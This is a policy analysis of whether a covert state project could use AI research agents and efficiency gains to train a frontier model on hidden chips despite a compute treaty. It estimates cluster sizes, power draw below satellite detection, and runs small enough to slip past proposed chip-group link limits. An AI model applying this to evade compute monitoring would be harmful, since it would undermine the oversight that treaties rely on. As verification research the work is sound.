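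Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much efficiency grows with research effort, how much research effort grows with model ability, and how much model ability grows with efficiency. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without further inputs. They set the first quantity at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which a model gains about one point for every 15 percent increase in efficiency. For progress to sustain itself, each one-point gain would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

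The actual gain is estimated at about 9 percent per point. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the company's 2026 models, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity benefit. A fourfold gain compounded over those 16 points works out to the 9 percent estimate. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

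Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, since staff estimated their own productivity. The figure also measures help with engineering tasks, but research depends on experiments too. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain in productivity raises research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent a point. A higher return on research effort would lower the threshold, however. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8 percent a point, which a fourfold gain would just meet. A twofold gain would need returns of about 3.5.

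The feedback from AI-made discoveries to later ones is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. The models it released in 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64 percent of the time. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

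Chan and colleagues agree that current systems have not reached the threshold and think newer ones are probably getting close. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

The condition applies directly to a covert project because it holds people and chips fixed. The 9 percent figure is harder to apply because it comes from a company with thousands of staff and rapidly growing compute. A project in which agents do most of the work might benefit more from a better model than Anthropic does, but it would have fewer people to catch the agents' mistakes.

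Cunningham and colleagues also analyse economic loops, in which more capable AI earns money that buys more chips and data. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the world economy, includes such a loop, with part of the extra output reinvested in compute. A covert project has no such loop because it cannot sell its discoveries, and money would not help much if every new chip went to a monitored site. Forecasts of acceleration that depend on growing investment are therefore of little use for predicting what such a project could do.

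A secret project also couldn't make up for this just by running more agents. METR tested how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model as it spent more on them. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People improved the same program at a steadier cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, but they fit the pattern in Kirgis and colleagues' tests, where agents stopped exploring long before their budget ran out. A project with tens of thousands of agents would have to spread them over many problems, and it might run short of ones worth working on.

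### Cheaper agents and abler agents

In the basic formula, enough mediocre researchers can replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year students could match a leading AI researcher. His model divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks, so doing the same task better also counts as higher efficiency.

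Neither kind of progress is enough on its own. If agents only come to need less computing, the tasks that require people hold up the rest. If agents only become more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1, and the lower return determines the pace.

Tadepalli estimated efficiency mainly from the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That compute fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. Tadepalli combined this with three other estimates and divided by the growth of research staff, which gave returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

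He measured capability by the length of task that AI can complete, using METR's data. From the task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He counted only the 46 percent of the growth in task length that an earlier study attributes to better software rather than more compute. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

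When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. The model leaves out experiment compute, which may be the tightest limit on a covert project.

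Tadepalli's conclusion about efficiency concerns the long run, and a covert project could start out with the opposite problem. In his model, L human researchers can never do more research than

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. Suppose a project has 200 scientists and enough chips for 150,000 digital workers, about what 10,000 H100-equivalents would supply on Epoch AI's estimate. If AI can do half the tasks, the project does as much research as about 1,160 people, just under the ceiling of 1,180. Doubling the number of agents would add less than 1 percent. Raising AI's share of the tasks from 50 to 60 percent would add more than 70 percent.

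So the project's first priority would be more capable agents, which it can get only by improving and retraining its model. Cheaper agents would matter later, once few tasks still needed people. But a small staff may be less of a handicap than it seems. A project with a tenth of a company's researchers has a tenth of the ceiling, though it could make up the difference by cutting the share of tasks that need people from 50 to about 20 percent. By Tadepalli's estimates, that would take one doubling of the task length that AI can handle. If people and agents could not substitute for each other at all across tasks, making up the difference would take about two and a half doublings.

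This result depends on sorting tasks by length. But a long programming job may be easier for an agent than a five-minute decision to abandon a line of research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed days of engineering but failed at that kind of judgement. If such decisions are the last tasks that need people, agents will take them over more slowly than the model predicts, even as the length of tasks they can complete grows.

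### Algorithms that need growing compute

The past record of efficiency gains may also overstate what a project with fixed chips could achieve. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run, and a factor of about 2.6 came from everything else. The transformer is one of the size-dependent changes, since it helps large runs far more than small ones.

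Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which a model's ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of its algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise ability only until A reaches T. Further gains then require more compute, which a covert project will never get. Chan and colleagues likewise expect r to be lower when compute is fixed or growing slowly.

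But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Developers with growing budgets had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a small run. A project with a fixed stock of chips would look for those methods, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody has measured how many such methods exist, so the historical figures cannot show how well a determined search would do.

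### A limited gain could be enough

All three 2026 papers are about whether acceleration can sustain itself, but a covert project needs only a particular efficiency gain and can stop once it has it. At an r of 0.7 the feedback loop weakens over time, but the table still shows a gain of more than a hundredfold in a little over five years, and smaller gains much sooner. The project's initial rate of progress therefore matters as much as whether progress accelerates. That rate depends on its chips and agents, which the AI Futures Project has tried to simulate.

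There may be plenty of room for improvement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI has taken over AI research, before reaching practical limits. A hundredfold gain is only two factors of ten. The range is an input to the group's model, not a measurement.

The gain could stall much earlier if agents are good at improving only some parts of training, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose agents can reduce the compute needed for steps that make up 90 percent of a training run, but not the other 10 percent. Even if those steps came to need almost no compute, the run would still use at least a tenth of the original amount. A hundredfold gain requires improving steps that make up at least 99 percent of the original compute. Agents will probably do best where a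 quick test shows whether a change worked, such as making inference faster, and worse on new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

Even a project that stalled after a tenfold efficiency gain could be dangerous. That gain would cut the illustrative run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which about 1,300 chips could finish in six months. The chips would draw roughly 1.3 megawatts, too little for satellites to find them reliably.

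## Training the final model on a small cluster

The project can use an efficiency gain to train its final model on fewer chips or in less time. The table shows the effect of several gains on the illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Efficiency gain | FLOP needed | Chips for a six-month run | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 12,700 | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 1,300 | 7.6 months |
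| 100 times | 10^24 | 130 | 23 days |
| 1,000 times | 10^23 | 13 | 2 days |

The last row is optimistic because a cluster also needs enough memory. Thirteen H100s have about one terabyte of memory in total. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 fills half of that when compressed for running, and training takes several times more memory than running. Once algorithms are a few hundred times more efficient, further improvements would probably shorten the training run more than they would shrink the cluster.

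A smaller run also evades safeguards designed for large ones. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites of about 5,000 chips could share a forbidden run. After a tenfold gain, the project would need only 1,300 chips, which fit at one site. Scher and Thiergart also suggest dividing declared chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links too slow for joint training. But 128 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in six months, so after a hundredfold gain a single group could complete the run.

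### How quickly efficiency has improved

The often-cited threefold yearly gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are higher, partly because they include some of the improvement in post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

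ability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give about 6 times a year.

The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50 times, mostly because k is uncertain. Only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough public data to estimate it. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain per year and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

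For each of several levels of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of compute any developer had used to reach that level, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Across levels, it fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60. Individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000, so a few unusual models can change the average a lot.

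In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that some of the starting models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is the better guide. The two sides were fairly close. For one DeepSeek model, the critic forecast that the compute needed would fall 13-fold over the year to September 2026, and MIRI forecast that it would fall 20-fold.

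In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho also worked on the estimates of 3 and 6 times, so the three estimates are not independent. He concedes that one of his statistical assumptions could be badly wrong, and that correcting it might make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

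| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Models that set a new record for ability | 6 | 2.6 |
| All training, best guess | 10 | 2.0 |
| Catching up with an existing model, median | 16 | 1.7 |
| Catching up with an existing model, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 |

A hidden project would have to match the output of the whole field to keep to the times in the last column.

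### Catching up and pulling ahead

Repeating what another developer has done is easier than doing it first. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its answers. They also know that the goal is achievable, and they often learn something about how the leader reached it. MIRI states that its figure of 16 to 60 times measures only this kind of catching up.

A state behind the frontier could expect rates like these until it matched the best model it could download or copy. After that, the estimate of 6 times a year is a better guide, because it is based on models that set new records and excludes those known to have learned from a larger model.

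Even at that rate, a state would not get far ahead very quickly. Ho and colleagues calculate that better algorithms and data, with training compute held fixed, would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units. A gain of that size would take nearly two years at 0.3 units a year, about one year at 0.5, and more than five years at 0.1.

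### Which gains appear in small runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the benefits of the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 change with the size of the training run. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The paper estimates that they would need 77 times as much at the size of training runs common in 2017. Most of the other innovations tested gave about the same small benefit at every size.

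In very small runs, all the tested improvements, including the transformer, together gave a gain of about 8 times. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenization raises this to about 76 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a gain of 22,000 times over the same period. A gain of 76 times is about six doublings and 22,000 times is about fourteen, so about 43 percent of past progress, counted in doublings, would appear in a very small run.

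For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the doublings. The remaining 12 percent amounts to a gain of only 2.6 times. The extrapolation is long, since their largest test model had 29 million weights. An earlier version of the paper, which Tadepalli used, put the total at 6,930 times.

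*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar split based on the original papers. It puts the gain from the transformer at 20 to 50 times, from mixtures of experts at 7 to 11, and from sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones, at about 5 to 7. All three help most in large runs. Layer normalisation, which keeps training stable, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, help at any size, but each gives a gain of only about 1.7 times. If all these gains are multiplied together, the methods that work at any size supply 11 to 14 percent of the doublings. The combined gain is probably smaller than this multiplication suggests, because Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations overlap.

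Sanderson and colleagues also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million weights. Together, layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention gave a 3.5-fold gain on the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain on the larger, so even these benefits seem to shrink as models grow. The team stopped each run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training schedule, so the results may not hold for finished models.

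Sanderson and colleagues stress that limits on hardware cannot stop all progress, and Barnett concluded that such limits would not slow it dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow it substantially. These positions are compatible if small improvements continue under a cap but large ones become rare.

### What scale dependence means for a hidden project

A project could still get the full benefit of an innovation that favours large runs, because the compute saved depends on the level of performance it wants to reach. On Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, an LSTM would need 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training to match an early transformer trained with about 4 × 10^19. The transformer gets this full 352-fold saving even though its own run is small. Similarly, if a new method cut the compute needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP models by a factor of a hundred, the state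 could train its model with 10^24 FLOP.

Such a method is hard to find through small tests. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, sparse attention roughly doubled the compute needed to reach a given result, but in the larger model it made almost no difference. A project that tested it only on the smaller model would have rejected it. The opposite mistake also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Both mistakes weaken the plan to screen ideas in small tests and repeat only the best at a larger size.

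The historical rates also overstate what a covert project could gain, because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale. That advantage rose each year as developers trained larger models, even without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of modern transformers that use mixtures of experts. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year, but measured against an ordinary transformer, it stays at twice the baseline. A covert project starts with the transformer, so it can count only new discoveries. If these resemble the 2.6-fold remainder, the project will fall far short of a hundredfold gain unless it finds another advance as large as the transformer or large gains elsewhere.

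### Better data

Data may be that other source. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained models using each year's best-known public recipe and text collection from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) attributes a 12-fold gain to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better recipes. Measured together, the two improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while a threefold yearly gain would have produced a 729-fold improvement. Counted in doublings, these small runs showed about 41 percent of the expected progress, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 43 percent. At 1.57-fold a year, a hundredfold gain would take about ten years.

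AI agents could probably do much of the work of filtering training data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers could train models on different data and compare their performance. But filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for poor text, and the web has a limited supply of good text. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can add to that supply.

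Some of the measured gain also comes from training models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of AI-written mathematics and code, with Meta's older Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about things like old forum posts, but benchmarks don't measure that. A state that wanted a model for one purpose, such as finding software flaws, could likewise benefit from training it mainly on relevant data. This would help less with a model meant to surpass people at everything.

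Andrej Karpathy's nanochat shows how the sources of progress combine. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6 of this drop, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and more efficient use of the chips 2.5. The factors other than hardware multiply to a hundredfold gain in about seven years, though some of those savings do not reduce FLOP. This breakdown is rough, and its writer says he has never trained a language model, but the total cost is easier to check.

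### Starting from a permitted model

The state may not need to train its model from scratch. It could use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of Google's BERT and took 3 percent of the compute to train. Epoch AI notes that such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Under a treaty that leaves existing models in use, a covert project would not need that compute, because it could distill one of those models.

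Producing enough training text would be easy. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so a run of 10^24 FLOP on a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights would use about 4.5 trillion tokens. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its own service, 10,000 hidden chips could generate that many in five days. If the project kept only a tenth of the output, generating enough would take about seven weeks.

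Distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. Epoch AI points out that distillation alone cannot take a developer beyond the ability of the models it has already trained. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each successive generation, and gives distillation as one reason, but these models are catching up with stronger ones that already exist. A project could partly get around this limit by having a model reason at length, which often produces better answers than replying quickly, and then training a copy to give those answers directly.

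Reinforcement learning offers a better chance of exceeding the original model. The developer gives the model tasks with checkable answers and adjusts its weights to favour whatever led to correct ones. According to Epoch AI's list of estimates, the first reasoning models, which were trained this way, improved on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. Individual post-training methods often bring gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times the pretraining compute.

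Training the final model can take a modest amount of compute. The MIRI draft caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden chips could exceed in little more than two days. MIRI believes that for most of the models in its catching-up study, post-training used less than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining, though xAI's Grok 4 used far more. A state could therefore start with a model that a company had legally pretrained and use its hidden chips only for post-training. Much of post-training consists of running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which is easier to divide among sites than pretraining.

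It is unclear how much more reinforcement learning can deliver. Today's leading models have already had a great deal of it, so the first tenfold gain is no longer available. Too few companies publish their post-training compute for anyone to measure a yearly rate. Epoch AI also cites evidence that better reinforcement-learning algorithms, like better architectures, can help more in larger runs. The model also needs good tasks to practise on. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such tasks, but a secret project could not buy them openly without attracting attention. It might have its agents write the tasks instead. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

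### Running the finished model

Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from shifting compute from training to use. MIRI compares two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, but it takes more compute to run because it writes many more reasoning tokens before each answer. MIRI's yearly rates leave out this extra compute.

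A covert project would also have to choose the size of its model. AI companies train fairly small models on far more text than would give the most capable model for the training compute, because small models take less compute to run. Patel and Han say that frontier models get up to 100 times as much text for their size as would be most efficient for training. With the same training compute, a model with 100 times as many training tokens per weight has a tenth as many weights, so it needs about a tenth as much compute to generate each token. If the covert project were short of training compute, it would instead train a larger model on less text and accept that the model takes more compute to run.

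How much this matters depends on what the state wants to do. By Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, each H100-equivalent supplies about 15 digital workers. At that rate, the 130 chips used for a training run that needs a hundredth of the compute would supply about 1,900 workers. A hidden stock of 20,000 chips, available once the research was over, would supply about 290,000. If the new model needed ten times as much compute for each task, these figures would fall to about 190 and 29,000.

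That is very few for transforming an economy, but it may be plenty for cyberattacks. MIRI cites a study in which language models developed working exploits for software flaws at about $24 each, and argues that for dangerous uses, whether a model can do a task matters more than what each attempt costs. The critic in the discussion replied that today's models are far from the point where cost stops mattering, and that it matters for economically useful work. The two views can both be right because an attack may need to succeed only once.

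The project could also distil its new model into one that takes less compute to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits distillation with most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. The new model would be the teacher, so the project would not need a stronger model from elsewhere.

A shortage of hidden chips limits the state only while it wants to keep the model secret. The state could move the weights to declared data centres on its own territory and run the new model on chips that serve permitted models. Limits on the links between groups of chips would not prevent this, because Scher and Thiergart designed them to allow text inference. They regard monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult even with inspectors' help. If China, for example, took over all the chips it had at the end of 2025, about 1.8 million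 H100-equivalents, it could run about 26 million digital workers, or 2.6 million if the model needed ten times as much compute to run.

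## How much compute the research route needs beside a secret frontier pretraining run

Doing research first saves a covert project compute only if the research needs little compute. Outsiders do not know how much it needs, and the evidence allows anything from a small fraction of a frontier training run's compute to many times that run's total. The effect on cluster size is clearer, since a tenfold efficiency gain lets the project do its final run on a tenth of the chips. That matters little to a state that can link several hundred thousand hidden chips, because it could already repeat the largest known run in weeks. It matters much more if the state has fewer chips, cannot link them, or wants a model well beyond today's. The arithmetic that follows uses published inputs as an illustration and is not a forecast.

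### How large a frontier run is

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With chips running at half their peak speed, that is about 31,700 H100-equivalent chip-years, or 116,000 H100-equivalents working for 100 days. Epoch AI also estimated the run's resources directly, at 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Those hours equal about 28,000 chip-years, which is within about a tenth of the first figure. Using that much electricity over 100 days means drawing an average of 129 megawatts, 13 times the level at which satellites reliably recognise a data centre.

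Part of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites than pretraining, so a state copying the run would need its largest cluster for only part of the compute.

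Companies have probably trained larger models since. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. However, developers now disclose so little that Epoch AI has had to estimate some models' compute from benchmark scores. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) estimates the largest pretraining runs from the size of the clusters that companies have built. Its estimates are 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026, 6 × 10^27 for 2027 and 2 × 10^28 for 2028. The 2026 figure assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. These estimates are informal, and the later ones are projections.

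A treaty breaker would also want a model better than Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. So secretly repeating Grok 4's training run with xAI's 2025 methods might produce a model no better than a free one. Newer methods would improve the result, but a state that wanted a decisive advantage would probably want a still more capable model.

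For that reason, the calculations below use two targets, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and one ten times as large. The larger run, at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, is slightly less than Nesov expects companies to use in 2027. On Ho and colleagues' scale of ability, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 units, while GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart. So even the larger target may be less than one generation ahead.

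### When research pays for itself

Let T be the compute for the run that the project wants to avoid, g the efficiency gain it finds, and R the compute it uses for agents and experiments. Since the final run still takes T/g, the research route is cheaper only if

R < T(1 − 1/g)

If a frontier pretraining run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the research makes training ten times more efficient, the project's final run takes about 3,200 chip-years. The project then uses less compute than the frontier run if its research takes less than 28,500 chip-years.

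| Run avoided (FLOP) | Efficiency gain | Final run (chip-years) | Chips to finish it in 100 days | Research must cost less than (chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 2 | 15,800 | 58,000 | 15,800 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10 | 3,200 | 11,600 | 28,500 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 100 | 320 | 1,200 | 31,400 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 2 | 158,000 | 579,000 | 158,000 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 10 | 31,700 | 116,000 | 285,000 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 100 | 3,200 | 11,600 | 314,000 |

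Raising the gain above tenfold adds little to the research budget, because a tenfold gain already removes 90 percent of the run. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold gain frees only about 2,900 more chip-years for the smaller target, though it also cuts the final cluster to a tenth of the size. If the research takes as much compute as the run it is meant to replace, no gain is large enough to make up for it.

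The same condition gives the smallest gain that justifies a given amount of research:

g > 1 / (1 − R/T)

A project that spent 20,000 chip-years on research would need a gain of at least 2.7 to break even on the smaller target, but only 1.07 on the larger one. Small improvements therefore save much more compute for a state aiming far beyond existing models, although testing them properly may take larger experiments.

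Even after a tenfold gain, the final run needs 11,600 chips, more than 700 times the 16 H100-equivalents above which Scher and colleagues would require states to monitor a cluster. A project would need a gain of about 2,000-fold to shrink the run enough to complete it in a year on 16 chips, and even then the chips might not have enough memory. With any gain that the evidence makes plausible, the final run would have to take place on an illegal cluster, which inspectors would have a chance of finding.

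### What the research might cost

The lowest estimate of R comes from Barnett, who studied 36 pretraining innovations whose published experiments used about 94 chip-years in total. Unpublished work could have used 300 times that much compute before reaching the limit of 28,500 chip-years. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough hardware. If so, a hidden stock of ordinary size would also be enough.

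The highest estimate is based on a leading company's use of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and that about half of its 2025 compute went to research and training. Its capacity averaged roughly a million over the year, so about 500,000 H100-equivalents were used for research and development. Spending figures give nearly the same result. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* cites projected spending of about $9 billion for 2025, which would rent 513,000 H100s for the year at $2 an hour each.

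OpenAI's research and development compute for one year was about 16 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. If a covert project needed as much to find a tenfold gain, the research route would take far more compute than a secret pretraining run the size of Grok 4's. To use no more compute than that run, the project would have to find the gain with about 6 percent of OpenAI's total.

OpenAI's budget overstates what such a project needs, though. It covers products, released models and attempts at new abilities as well as cheaper training, and a project with a single goal could skip most of that. The money also buys less computation than the chips' peak speed implies. When Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars, they assume that chips reach only 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, and experiments usually reach even less. On the other hand,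 OpenAI benefited from what other laboratories discovered that year, and a covert project could not count on that.

An illustrative middle value for the research is 20,000 chip-years, which 20,000 hidden chips could supply in one year. That is about 4 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025 and about 200 times the total in Barnett's catalogue. If the research cuts the compute for the final run tenfold, the research and the final run together take 23,200 chip-years. This is 27 percent less than the direct run, a small saving for the risk the state takes.

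OpenAI has already done something similar in public. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI got more out of improving post-training than out of a larger run. But once experiments are included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Relying on research in this way is a poor way to save compute, but it could help someone hide a large cluster.

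A covert project can also gain improvements without doing the research itself. Companies behind the frontier already do this. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Under a treaty, the leaders would be the monitored laboratories, and their discoveries might leak. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one reply argues that the plan lets monitored laboratories add compute but tightly limits their work on algorithms because algorithms, unlike compute, can spread to covert projects.

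However, leaks help both routes. If a threefold improvement leaked from a monitored laboratory, a direct run that would otherwise take 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 10,600 chip-years. That is about half of the 20,000 chip-years spent on research in the illustration, so the state would do better to use the leaked method and train immediately.

### Stocks large enough to skip the research

A state with many hidden chips may care less about total compute than about how soon it can finish. The table shows how long various stocks of chips would take to complete a direct run if all the chips could work together at half speed.

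| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19 months | 16 years | 63 years |
| 50,000 | 8 months | 6 years | 25 years |
| 150,000 | 77 days | 2 years | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 million | 8 days | 77 days | 10 months |

The last column uses Nesov's projection for 2028. It is the right comparison for the largest stocks because the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 1.5 million hidden chips is for the start of 2029. By then, a run the size of Grok 4's would probably be far behind the frontier. That stock could finish such a run in eight days but would need ten months to match the frontier.

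At the upper extreme, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an open American national project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts. A hidden stock of 1.5 million chips would need more than eight years to match that run, or 100 days with a 31-fold efficiency gain.

Whether a state finishes sooner by doing research first depends on how fast its algorithms improve. Suppose it puts all its chips on research, its algorithms become y times more efficient each year, and it then switches all the chips to the final run. Each day of research delays the run by a day but also shortens it. Research saves time overall only while the run would take longer than 1/ln(y) years, which is about 11 months if efficiency triples each year and about five months if it grows tenfold. Once the run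 would take less than that, the state finishes sooner by starting it.

This gives a rule for which stocks are small enough for research to help. If S is the number of hidden chips and T is in chip-years, research first is quicker only if

S < T × ln(y)

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Largest stock for which research saves time, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | The same, 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 130,000 |
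| 3 times | 35,000 | 350,000 |
| 10 times | 73,000 | 730,000 |

A state with 20,000 chips that improved its algorithms threefold a year would finish in 17 months, after six months of research and 11 of training, compared with 19 months if it trained without doing research first. If its algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would finish in 12 months. If they improved only 1.5-fold, it should start training on the first day. A project this small would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole field does, so research may save it little time on the smaller target.

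The advantage of research is clearer for larger targets. With 20,000 chips, a direct run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP takes 16 years, which is too long for a secret project. Research gains of tenfold a year would cut the total to about two years, and gains of threefold a year would cut it to about three and a half.

With 500,000 linked chips, the project could complete the smaller run in 23 days, less time than many experiments take, so research cannot speed it up in practice. The chips could supply the illustrative 20,000 chip-years of research in about two weeks, but the project would have to wait longer than that for test results.

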